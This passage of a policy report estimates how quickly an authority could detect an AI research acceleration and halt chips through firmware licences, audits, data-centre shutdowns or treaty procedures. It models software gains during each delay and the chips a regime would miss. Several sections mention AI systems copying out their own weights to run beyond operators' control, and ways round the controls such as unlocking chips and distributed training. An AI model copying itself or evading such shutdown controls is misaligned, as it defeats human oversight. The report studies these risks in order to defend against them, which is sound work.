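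It had not become law by 4 December, because Congress still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. The package will probably become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Trump signed last year's on 18 December 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). But lawmakers can still drop a chip measure late in the process. In 2025, a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and supported by the White House got the Gain AI Act removed. The act would have given American customers first claim on AI chips.

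Under the March 2026 text that Rehman quotes, the government would have up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on exported chips. If Trump signs the bill in December 2026, that deadline would fall in December 2027, about 31 months after the bill's introduction. The original version allowed 180 days. For "enhanced" mechanisms, the government would have two years to make an assessment and two more to impose a requirement, which could take until the end of 2030. Eastland's sources say the bills have changed little, but the final text had not been published when they spoke.

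Rehman wants the Commerce Department to act well before these deadlines, but comparable laws suggest that it may need much of the time allowed. Last year's defence act, for example, allowed 450 days, until March 2027, to implement its new rules on American investment in foreign technology.

The Chip Security Act covers only tracking, so a licensing regime would need its own law. Congress would have to pass that law only once. Refusing a licence would then be an administrative decision, more like a Commerce Department letter than a bill. The Chip Security Act's 19 months in Congress are therefore a guide to how long it might take to set up a licensing regime, not how long each emergency decision would take. If an acceleration began before the law was in place, the authority would not yet have the power to refuse licences.

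Governments can also ask companies to accept controls voluntarily. Six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI on 29 September 2026. On 3 December they agreed on dates for some of its main steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, 93 days after the signing, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, 124 days after the signing. That is quicker than passing a new law, but the government could not force a company to keep its promise.

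### Talks between the United States and China

A government might hesitate to stop its own leading developer if a rival country's developers could carry on. The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but so far they have agreed mainly to continue those discussions.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their teams discussed AI during economic talks in September. At a summit in Washington later that month, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the wider dialogue would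 meet by November.

The September agreement left out most of what an emergency channel needs. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its AI companies report such incidents at home. The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff for the work.

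Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The meeting brought a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

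Six months after the first agreement, the incident channel still seems to have been only a plan. Even a working channel would only carry warnings, and each government would still have to decide whether to believe them and whether to stop any chips. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

### Fixed deadlines in a treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much faster procedure. Any member state that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection, which the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention sets a deadline for almost every step:

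1. The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country.
2. The treaty organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to block it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. This takes a three-quarters majority of all its members.
3. The accused state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival.
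4. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it.
5. The inspectors have 30 days after the inspection to complete their final report.

If the inspectors arrive 12 hours after the notice, they must be inside within five days of the notice and can finish within eight and a half days. The accused state may cover equipment and protect documents unrelated to chemical weapons. AI companies would want similar protection for their trade secrets.

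The voting rule matters as much as the deadlines. An inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it within half a day, so a divided council can't delay it. If most members had to approve each inspection instead, a few undecided governments could delay it.

The convention sets no deadline for governments to agree on what to do about a violation. It also can't make a state request an inspection, and none had done so by 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect. A request is a public accusation, which hurts the accuser if inspectors find nothing, and states have preferred less confrontational procedures. So although governments were willing to promise access within days, that promise had not been tested.

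The table compares the government cases. "Time to decide" runs from the first public step to the decision, so it leaves out any earlier private discussion.

| Action | Legal basis | Time to decide | Time from decision to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Nvidia, August 2022 | Existing powers | Not public | Immediate |
| November 2026 rule, new shipments | Existing powers | At least 3.5 months | 3 days |
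| November 2026 rule, data centres already serving Chinese firms | Existing powers | At least 3.5 months | Up to 93 days |
| White House AI accord | Voluntary | Not public | 93 to 124 days for the first controls |
| Chip Security Act | New law | 19 months so far | Up to a year after enactment for the main requirement |
| US–China incident channel | Political agreement | 4 months from the first agreement to hold talks | No start date announced |
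| Challenge inspection | Treaty in force | 12 hours to block a request | About 5 days from notice to access |

### Would a clearer emergency bring faster action?

All of this evidence is indirect. The company cases were security incidents, in which investigators could look for a break-in and identify a victim. In an intelligence explosion, the first evidence might be a run of unusually good research results. There are also only four company cases, and three come from OpenAI, so they may reflect how one company works. Incidents that nobody discovered or disclosed are missing, and including them would make the average delay longer.

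A severe emergency could speed up decisions, but much less so if officials had no draft order and no legal power to issue one. The Chip Security Act moved quickly in its last month, after a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed drew attention to smuggled chips. Sponsors and party leaders publicly pressed for its inclusion in defence legislation on 9 November, and the last approval came 24 days later. In the same period, the Commerce Department announced its new rule and Nvidia began requiring some overseas customers to use its tracking software. But the scandal helped to finish work that was almost complete. Officials and lawmakers had drafted the rule and the bill months before, and the Senate had already put the bill into its defence package.

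Higher stakes could also lead to longer disputes. Stopping the country's leading AI developer would cost it a lot of money, and the developer could argue that its results were ordinary progress. Officials would have to weigh uncertain evidence against the fear of falling behind China. The Treasury and Commerce departments already disagreed on that question when only one cloud company was at stake. The one-week decision time in the earlier example is plausible if the authority already has the legal power to refuse licences, a prepared procedure and evidence its officials accept. If any of these were missing, the decision could take months, judging by the delays in the table.

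## Does the whole delay fit inside the fast scenarios?

A well-prepared authority could stop covered chips about two weeks after an acceleration began, but one that had to wait for a yearly audit would need about ten months. In two weeks, software would improve by only about 7% near the start of full automation, but by more than 100% once progress is ten times as fast as today.

### Three complete delays

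The table adds up the average detection, decision and shutdown times from earlier sections. The sums are this report's own and assume that the restraint works.

| Chain of delays | Detection | Decision | Shutdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 10 days | 1 day | 3.4 days | About 14 days |
| Improvised | 13 days | 7 days | 10.2 days | About 30 days |
| Slow | 212 days | 93 days | 3.4 days | About 300 days |

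In the prepared chain, an evaluator inside the company reviews efficiency data every week and notices an eightfold pace after about ten days. The authority has a draft order ready and decides within a day, as quickly as OpenAI acted once it recognised its security incidents. The chips use firmware licences that last 6.8 days, with no spares. With bad luck at every step, this chain would take about 21 days.

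In the improvised chain, nobody is looking for an acceleration. The company takes eight days to notice one, as long as OpenAI took to notice the Hugging Face breach. The authority hears about it five days later, roughly as long as news of the September pause took to reach the press. Officials have the legal power to refuse licences but need a week to agree to use it. The shutdown takes longer because each chip holds one spare licence.

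In the slow chain, the next yearly audit is 182 days away on average, and the company publishes a summary 30 days after receiving the auditor's report. The authority then gives the developer 93 days before it refuses any licences, the same grace period that the Commerce Department's November rule gave existing data centres. The total is 308 days, rounded to 300 below. This is a low estimate, because it allows the auditor no time to write the report and assumes that the first audit catches the change.

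An early alarm would not help much if the authority then had to write a new rule. The November rule took at least three and a half months to prepare. With the same grace period and the prepared chain's detection and shutdown times, the total would still exceed 200 days.

Yearly audits may also start too late. Illinois does not require them until 2028, but Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

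### Software gains during each delay

The growth model from earlier gives the gain during any delay. If software starts the delay with an efficiency of 1 and a growth rate of g a year, then after t years its efficiency is

S = (1 − (1 − 1/r) × g × t)^(−r/(r − 1))

With r = 1.5, the final exponent is −3. At the start of full automation g is 1.8, and once the pace is ten times higher g is 18. For the improvised chain at the higher pace, the calculation runs as follows:

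- t = 30 ÷ 365 = 0.0822 years
- (1 − 1/1.5) × 18 × 0.0822 = 0.493
- 1 − 0.493 = 0.507
- S = 0.507^(−3) = 7.7

By the time they stopped, the 100,000 chips in the opening case would be able to do the work of 770,000.

The next table repeats the calculation for each delay and several versions of the model. Its last column gives the time software would take to become three times as efficient, the invented limit from the earlier example about audit cycles. A delay "fits" if it is shorter than that time.

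| Scenario | Gain in 14 days | Gain in 30 days | Gain in 300 days | Time to a threefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5, start of full automation | 1.07-fold | 1.16-fold | 7.7-fold | 187 days |
| r = 1.5, pace already ten times today's | 2.2-fold | 7.7-fold | No answer | 19 days |
| Forethought's median jump, to eight times today's pace | 1.75-fold | 3.4-fold | Over 100,000-fold | 27 days |
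| r = 0.5, start of full automation | 1.07-fold | 1.15-fold | 2.5-fold | 406 days |
| r = 0.5, after a jump to ten times today's pace | 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 16-fold | 41 days |
| Strict limit on experiments, start of full automation | 1.07-fold | 1.15-fold | 2.8-fold | 329 days |

The prepared chain fits every row, though at the tenfold pace with r = 1.5 it has only five days to spare. The improvised chain fits easily at the start of full automation, but takes too long at the tenfold pace unless r is low. The slow chain fits only where progress slows after automation.

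The 7.7-fold gain appears twice because the modeled gain depends only on pace multiplied by time. Thirty days at ten times the pace produce the same gain as 300 days at the original pace.

One cell has no answer because, at the tenfold pace with r = 1.5, the model's software improvement becomes infinite after 61 days. Ord expects the pace to level off instead, since each round of improvement takes some minimum time. If the pace stayed at ten times today's, software would improve 2-fold in 14 days, 4.4-fold in 30 and about 2.7 million-fold in 300. Both the slow chain and the improvised chain would therefore exceed the threefold limit even without the model's implausible infinite improvement.

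### The stage at which the alarm comes

If the 60-day licences in the opening case had their full term left when full automation began, software would improve 1.4-fold before they expired. At a steady ten times today's pace, it would improve 19-fold in the same 60 days. A 60-day licence could therefore be short enough in the first month of full automation and far too long eighteen months later.

An alarm that comes only at the tenfold pace also comes after most of the gains. On the gradual path with r = 1.5, a 14-day response at that stage would limit the further gain to 2.2-fold, but a thousandfold gain would already have happened.

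It would be hard to detect the acceleration early on this path by measuring efficiency, because growth starts at today's rate and rises gradually. With the 25% measurement error assumed earlier, tests would take about 29 weeks to show a departure from the old trend. By then software would be 3.4 times as efficient, past the threefold limit, although efficiency would be growing only 1.5 times as fast as it is today.

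The ten-day detection time in the prepared chain therefore applies to a sudden jump, not to a gradual start. To stop chips within 14 days of a gradual start, an authority would have to act on the extent of automation, before the pace had visibly changed.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest one such trigger in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They argue that governments should revise any plans that assume slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. Their trigger would prompt a reassessment, not a shutdown, and they do not derive the 50% figure from a model of how fast progress would become. Language models drafted most of the paper under the direction of human researchers, so it is best read as a proposal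 rather than as independent evidence.

If progress jumps suddenly, there may be no slow early stage. The authority may also have less time than the table shows, because Forethought's simulations use a recent doubling time of three months for software efficiency, whereas the table uses 4.5 months. At the faster rate, the threefold gain in Forethought's median case would take about 18 days instead of 27. The prepared chain would still fit within 18 days, but the improvised one would take almost two weeks too long.

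The starting rate is uncertain in the gradual model too. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware explains part of that fall, so the top of the range is an upper limit for software. If software did improve 900-fold a year, the threefold gain would take 49 days at the start of full automation. At ten times that pace it would take about five days, and even the prepared chain would be too slow.

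### When progress slows down after automation

At r = 0.5, the equation simplifies to S = 1 + g × t, so software improves by the same amount each month instead of by the same percentage. Starting from today's pace, it would improve only 2.5-fold even by the end of the slow chain.

A low r gives less protection if automation greatly speeds up software progress at the start. With a starting pace ten times today's, software would still improve 1.7-fold in 14 days at r = 0.5, compared with 2.2-fold at r = 1.5. Over two weeks, the starting pace matters more than r because diminishing returns have little time to take effect, but over 300 days r matters a great deal.

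The strict limit on experiments represents Whitfill and Wu's most pessimistic result, in which extra researchers add nothing without extra computation for experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, cumulative research input, R, grows by a fixed amount each year. If r is still 1.5 and software starts at the same growth rate, its efficiency after t years is (1 + 1.2t)^1.5. The slow chain just fits, with a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency. Progress never reaches the tenfold pace, because adding automated researchers cannot make the experiments run faster.

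A milder shortage of computation for experiments would not slow progress enough. Forethought's median case already includes one, and progress in that case is still too fast for the improvised chain. The case for tolerating a slow response therefore depends on the shortage being severe, and the evidence that it would be is weak.

### Where shorter delays would help most

Detection is the longest part of each chain, at about 70% of the prepared and slow chains and 43% of the improvised one. Shutdown takes between a quarter and a third of each of the two faster chains, but about 1% of the slow one.

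If the authority could replace the 6.8-day licences with 12-hour licences that chips use up before renewing, the average shutdown time would fall from 3.4 days to 6 hours. At ten times today's pace, this would lower the gain during the prepared chain from 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold. In the slow chain, it would lower the gain from 7.7-fold to 7.5-fold at the start of full automation.

Very long licences are a larger problem, even when detection takes months. With the 60-day licences of the opening case, the slow chain would last about 27 days longer on average, and software would improve about 10-fold instead of 7.7-fold. Moving from yearly to quarterly audits would help much more than shortening licences, saving 137 days and reducing the 7.7-fold gain to about 2.5-fold, below the threefold limit.

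Removing the spare licence is an obvious way to shorten the improvised chain, and would save 6.8 days. Saving a few days helps most when progress is already fast. At ten times today's pace, the gain would fall from 7.7-fold to 4.2-fold, but at the start of full automation it would fall only from 1.16-fold to 1.12-fold.

Deciding faster would also save time, but the decisions might be worse. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the events of the past century squeezed into ten years. In that version, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

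A one-day decision to stop a leading developer's chips would carry similar risks, because officials would have little time to check whether the efficiency data were wrong or the company had an innocent explanation. The prepared chain is realistic only if they have answered most of those questions beforehand.

### Simulations and war games

Forethought's simulation provides a comparison for the gains at the tenfold pace. It gives a 40% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in four months. Forethought equates three years of progress with a thousandfold rise in effective computation, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the software using it. At a constant growth rate, a thousandfold rise over four months would mean a 2.2-fold gain in 14 days and a 5.5-fold gain in 30.

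These figures are close to the table's 2.2-fold and 7.7-fold, so the tenfold pace is not an extreme assumption by Forethought's estimates. A 300-day response would arrive after the four months had ended.

War games give some evidence about how officials might behave, but less about how long they would take. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a RAND exercise in which players act as senior members of the US National Security Council. They face a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in game time, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control caused it.

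The designers chose that week rather than measuring it, though it is close to the ten days of detection in the prepared chain. The disagreements among players are more informative. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and many wanted to know the cause before acting. An authority that saw a sudden rise in efficiency could face a similar problem, because a few good research results and the start of an intelligence explosion might look alike for weeks.

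Players also wanted a plan, written before the crisis, for finding and shutting down compromised systems. They thought the United States had neither such a plan nor the ability to carry one out.

In 2026, senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France took part in table-top exercises in which criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They relied on the developer's account of the risks and found it politically difficult to act against a company their government had supported. International negotiations were too slow to help.

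All three difficulties would probably arise if a national authority had to stop its country's leading AI developer, so one week seems an optimistic decision time for the improvised chain. However, neither exercise involved software-driven acceleration or chips that the players could stop by refusing licences. Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Such a game could test the chains more directly if it withheld the cause from the players and recorded how long they took to decide.

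### Efficiency and dangerous capabilities

The threefold limit applies to efficiency, but an authority would care about what the AI can do. By Forethought's rough estimate, effective computation has recently grown tenfold a year. At that rate, a threefold gain equals about six months of recent AI progress, a 2.2-fold gain about four months, and a 7.7-fold gain almost eleven months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that GPT-4 used 100,000 to a million times as much effective computation in training as GPT-2. A 7.7-fold gain is about a sixth of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

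This conversion could overstate the danger. Ord points out that even unlimited computation might not make today's kinds of AI good at tasks whose results are hard to score. An acceleration could then produce systems that excel at programming and mathematics but aren't equally good at, say, political strategy. Better training methods also add no new abilities until a developer has trained a new model with them, and a stop within 14 or 30 days would prevent most of those training runs from finishing.

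The model could also understate the danger. Ord describes it as a model of an efficiency explosion and considers it something of a lower bound, because automated researchers could also make AI more intelligent. Chan and colleagues note that mediocre researchers, however many, may be unable to replace one genius. If the systems became better researchers as well as more efficient ones, research could speed up more than the efficiency figures indicate.

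The table spreads gains evenly over time, but many would arrive together when a developer finished a new model. Suppose progress is ten times as fast as today and a new model appears every twelve weeks, each bringing the whole 64-fold gain at once. A 14-day delay would have a one-in-six chance of including a release, and a 30-day delay would have more than a one-in-three chance. If a release came during the delay, the authority would face almost the whole jump, however quickly the chips stopped afterwards.

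Ord warns that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by weaker models. A dangerous capability might first appear in a system already far beyond the threshold. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. An authority would then know roughly when the next jump was due and could try to decide before it came.

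### What a late stop would still prevent

A stop would still have some value after the threefold limit had passed. At a steady ten times today's pace, software improves 4.4-fold every 30 days. Stopping the chips on day 60 would leave software 19 times as efficient as when the delay began, rather than the 85 times it would reach by day 90.

The same applies to the slow chain. On the gradual path with r = 1.5, software is 7.7 times as efficient after 300 days of full automation. Without a stop, it would be 1,000 times as efficient about eight months later. A stop at 300 days would come long after the threefold limit was passed, but it would prevent a further 130-fold gain. Most of the gain comes in the later months, so an authority that had missed the start would still have good reason to act.

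A late stop does less good if progress is slowing on its own. At r = 0.5, starting from today's pace, software would be 2.5 times as efficient as today after 300 days and only 3.7 times as efficient eight months later. The authority would interrupt just as much work to prevent a much smaller gain. It would also stop any safety research running on the chips, and Chan and colleagues think AI might speed up that research too.

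Stopping the chips cannot undo software gains already made. If the authority later allowed the developer's chips to restart, research would resume from the improved software. In the model, after the 7.7-fold gain in the slow chain, research would resume at about twice its original pace, so the next threefold gain would take about three months instead of six.

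## Would stopping the licensed chips stop the progress?

Stopping all of a developer's chips would end its automated research at once, even if its recent gains came entirely from better methods. But progress could continue on chips that the authority can't stop. No licensing regime is in force, so that currently means every AI chip in the world. Even a regime that covered every chip outside China would leave about a tenth of the world's AI computing power running.

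### Automated researchers stop with their chips

Automated researchers are programs, so a stop removes as many of them as the chips were running. Chan and colleagues estimate how many that could be. They put the capacity that OpenAI has for running models at about 10^13 tokens a day, tokens being the word fragments in which language models read and write. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about one working day for a person. OpenAI could therefore run about

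10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million at today's running costs.

According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI used chips with the combined peak speed of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, split roughly evenly between research and serving users. That works out at about ten automated researchers per H100, with half the chips left free for experiments. If the 100,000 chips in the opening case were H100s, they would support about a million researchers, and stopping the chips would stop all of them.

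The developer's human staff could carry on, but there would be only a few thousand of them, and they would have no chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues think AI progress today would slow dramatically if the field had a tenth as many human researchers. Going from a million researchers to a few thousand would be a far deeper cut.

However, the stop has to be nearly complete. If each chip can run ten automated researchers, a developer that rented 1,000 H100s not covered by the licensing could run 10,000 automated researchers.

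### What the uncovered chips could do

Let u be the share of the world's AI computing power in uncovered chips. If new methods make every chip 1/u times as productive, the uncovered chips can do what the whole stock did before. With software efficiency growing at a rate g, this takes

t = ln(1/u) ÷ g

Sixfold yearly growth means g = ln 6, or about 1.79. For u = 10%, the uncovered chips need a tenfold gain, which takes 2.30 ÷ 1.79 = 1.28 years, or about 15 months. At ten times that pace, it takes 47 days.

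The calculation assumes that the new methods reach whoever holds the uncovered chips. A developer would try to keep the methods secret, but secrets in AI have not lasted long. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate of four months for open models in general. These gaps are only a rough guide to how fast methods leak, since rivals also make their own discoveries. A thief or a departing employee could pass on a method much sooner.

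The gains must also work on a smaller stock of chips. At the 1.5-fold yearly improvement cited earlier for small training runs, a tenfold gain would take almost six years.

Another weakness of the seven-week figure is that it assumes research continues at the accelerated pace, even though a stop would remove most of the automated researchers. In the simple growth model, the pace is proportional to the number of researchers, so cutting the chips to 10% would slow research from ten times today's pace to today's pace. The uncovered chips would then need 11 to 15 months for the tenfold gain, depending on whether progress accelerated again. The cut would slow research less if researchers often duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.6, Forethought's value for the returns to having more researchers, the pace would fall only to 2.5 times today's and the gain would take about six months.

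Seven weeks is therefore a better guide to what could happen before the stop. Suppose the pace is tenfold, r = 1.5 and all the gains made during the authority's delay leak. After the prepared chain's 14 days, uncovered chips making up 10% of the stock could then do 22% of what the whole stock did at the start of the delay. After the improvised chain's 30 days, they could do 77%.

An authority should worry before the uncovered chips can match the whole world's earlier capacity, because the danger in the opening case comes from one developer. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were about 9% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI's figures imply for the world at the end of 2025. An uncovered tenth of that stock would be 2 million, so someone who gathered all of it and had OpenAI's methods could match OpenAI without improving on them. But those chips belong to many owners who use them for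 other work, and only a government would be likely to gather a large part of them.

### How much computing power would be uncovered?

A US-led regime would struggle to get u below 10%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

China's own production is small, so smuggling matters a good deal. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer, to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power and about 3% of the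 world's. It implies a Chinese total of around 2 million, so the 10% probably already includes the smuggled chips.

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that diversion to China is indisputable but its exact volume is unknown.

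A regime that relied on Nvidia alone would leave much more computing power uncovered. Google holds about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from its own chips, called TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The TPUs Google holds therefore make up about 19% of the world's stock. Adding China's 10% brings the uncovered share to at least 29%, before counting chips from Amazon and AMD. That share may be growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as all of China had at the end of 2025.

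Restraints that covered only the leading developers would leave most of the world's chips running. The five developers that Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 30% of the total. Epoch AI found that the five largest chip owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% at that time, because they also rent computing power to other customers.

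The table shows the 1/u calculation for these cases. The shares come from estimates made at slightly different dates, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Covered chips | Uncovered share (u) | Gain needed (1/u) | Time at sixfold growth a year | Time at ten times that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips outside China | 10% | 10-fold | 15 months | 47 days |
| All chips in the United States | 28% | 3.6-fold | 9 months | 26 days |
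| Nvidia chips outside China | At least 29% | At most 3.4-fold | At most 8 months | At most 25 days |
| Chips owned by the five largest owners | 29% | 3.4-fold | 8 months | 25 days |
| Chips used by five leading developers | 70% | 1.4-fold | 2 months | 7 days |

Every row assumes that the restraint works on all the chips it is meant to cover, including those sold years ago.

### How soon restraints could be in place

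Petrie thought in 2024 that, in the best case, licensing firmware could be ready within a year for both new chips and those already sold. A more secure version built into the hardware would take two to four years to appear in new chips. The table also includes an estimate by Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari, which allows four years for the mechanism to spread. Petrie's hardware figure also comes from Aarne and colleagues, so the two estimates are not independent.

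| Route | Time needed | Date if work began in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence, old and new chips (Petrie) | About 1 year at best | January 2028 |
| Hardware licence, first new chips (Petrie) | 2 to 4 years | January 2029 to January 2031 |
| On-chip mechanism, developed (Aarne and colleagues) | 18 months to 4 years | Mid-2028 to January 2031 |
| On-chip mechanism, widespread (Aarne and colleagues) | 5.5 to 8 years | Mid-2032 to January 2035 |

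Research may be automated before hardware restraints are ready. The length of task that AI can complete used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from the recent trend that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. AI that can do this might still depend on people for other parts of the work. But of the routes in the table, only firmware would be in use by mid-2028. Hardware restraints would be ready in time only if full automation took until well into the 2030s.

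The four-year estimate for the spread of new chips may be too long. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and every new chip had a restraint, older chips would provide 40% of total computing power one year after the launch, 16% after two years and 3% after four. With China outside the regime, the share of computing power without restraints, u, would be about 24% after two years and 12% after four. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, older chips would still provide 20% of the total after four years.

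The number of uncovered chips needn't fall with their share, though, because the old ones would keep running until they wore out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years. At ten researchers per H100, the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 could run 200 million automated researchers, however many new chips manufacturers had added since. So although the share u shows how much of the world's research a stop would interrupt, the size of the workforce that could survive it depends on the absolute number of uncovered chips.

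Restraints can reach those old chips only through a firmware update, which the owners would have to install. Petrie suggests that manufacturers could make the update a condition of the warranty, but people who buy smuggled chips have no warranty. Petrie's evidence also concerns the H100, which by January 2026 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Most of the revenue came from the newer B300. Later chips probably keep the H100's security features, but engineers would have to adapt the firmware to each design.

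An owner could also unlock a covered chip. If the manufacturer released one version of the firmware with a serious flaw, an owner who stopped updating at that version could exploit the flaw indefinitely. Petrie also accepts that a firmware licence would not resist every physical attack. Many of these attacks would need delicate work or expensive equipment, so an owner might unlock a few chips but find it hard to unlock thousands.

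### Copied models and scattered chips

Someone with chips that the restraints don't cover could avoid the delay of training a new model by obtaining a copy of an existing model's weights. Weights are files, so whoever has them can run the model on any suitable chips, and a model that already does expert research could resume work the same day. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would support more than six million automated researchers if they all ran such a model. Even 1% of those chips would support 66,000.

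A person could steal a model's weights, or an AI system could copy them out. Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident and warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure, in networks that are hard to contain. Stopping the licensed chips would not shut down any part of such a network that ran on chips the licensing didn't cover.

They suggest that governments consider requiring some automated research to take place on isolated networks, so that neither weights nor sensitive results can leak. This would make a later stop much more effective, because if nothing had leaked, the uncovered chips would be no more productive than before and the 1/u calculation would not apply. But the isolation would have to be in place before the acceleration began, since withdrawing a licence does not affect copies that have already leaked.

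Distributed training weakens a stop in a different way. The chips in a large training run normally exchange results constantly over fast links, so developers put them in one place. Developers can instead have groups of chips at separate sites train independently and combine their results occasionally over slower connections. Ansari lists this among the main threats to governing AI through computing power.

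Spreading a training run over many sites would help a developer get around the restraints only if some of its chips were not covered. Someone with a few thousand uncovered chips in each of several countries could train a model that no single site could handle. Distributed training matters less for running automated researchers, which don't need fast links between sites.

### Shutting down the large sites

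An authority may not need chip-level restraints to stop the leading developers, because much of the computing power they use is in large, visible data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database that uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 such sites, which together hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors could visit all 86, and an order to the operator or the power company could shut each one down.

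The opening case is also unusual in that the developer owns its data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. The authority could therefore give its order to a cloud provider instead of the developer. The order could also be narrower than a refused licence. Chan and colleagues suggest working with data-centre operators on ways to pause specific AI research workloads, which would let an operator keep serving hospitals, banks and other customers on the same site.

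This is a good reply to the claim that a stop would come too late because restraints take years to install. Shutting down a frontier developer's site could work now if the country's government is willing to act, and it would cover every make and generation of chip. It would work less well if the operator refused, and not at all if the government refused. The 44% figure also does not show that the rest of the world's computing power is in equally large sites. Some of it may be in large data centres that Epoch AI has not yet added, and some is in small ones.

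China's sites appear to be smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That makes it harder for a Chinese developer to catch up quickly, but it is still a great deal of computing power for anyone with a copied model.

Chip-level restraints would help most with chips that other methods fail to control because they are hidden, smuggled or owned by someone who won't obey. At present, those chips are the least likely to have a restraint. A licence built into future chips would gradually change this, but the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled into China would keep working until they wore out.

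## Could shorter licences or rules set in advance act in time?

Shorter licences and rules set in advance could remove almost all the time an authority spends deciding and then waiting for covered chips to stop. In the improvised chain, that would cut the delay from about 30 days to about two weeks. These measures would do much less to shorten the time needed to notice an acceleration, which is the longest part of each of the three chains.

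### Stopping by default

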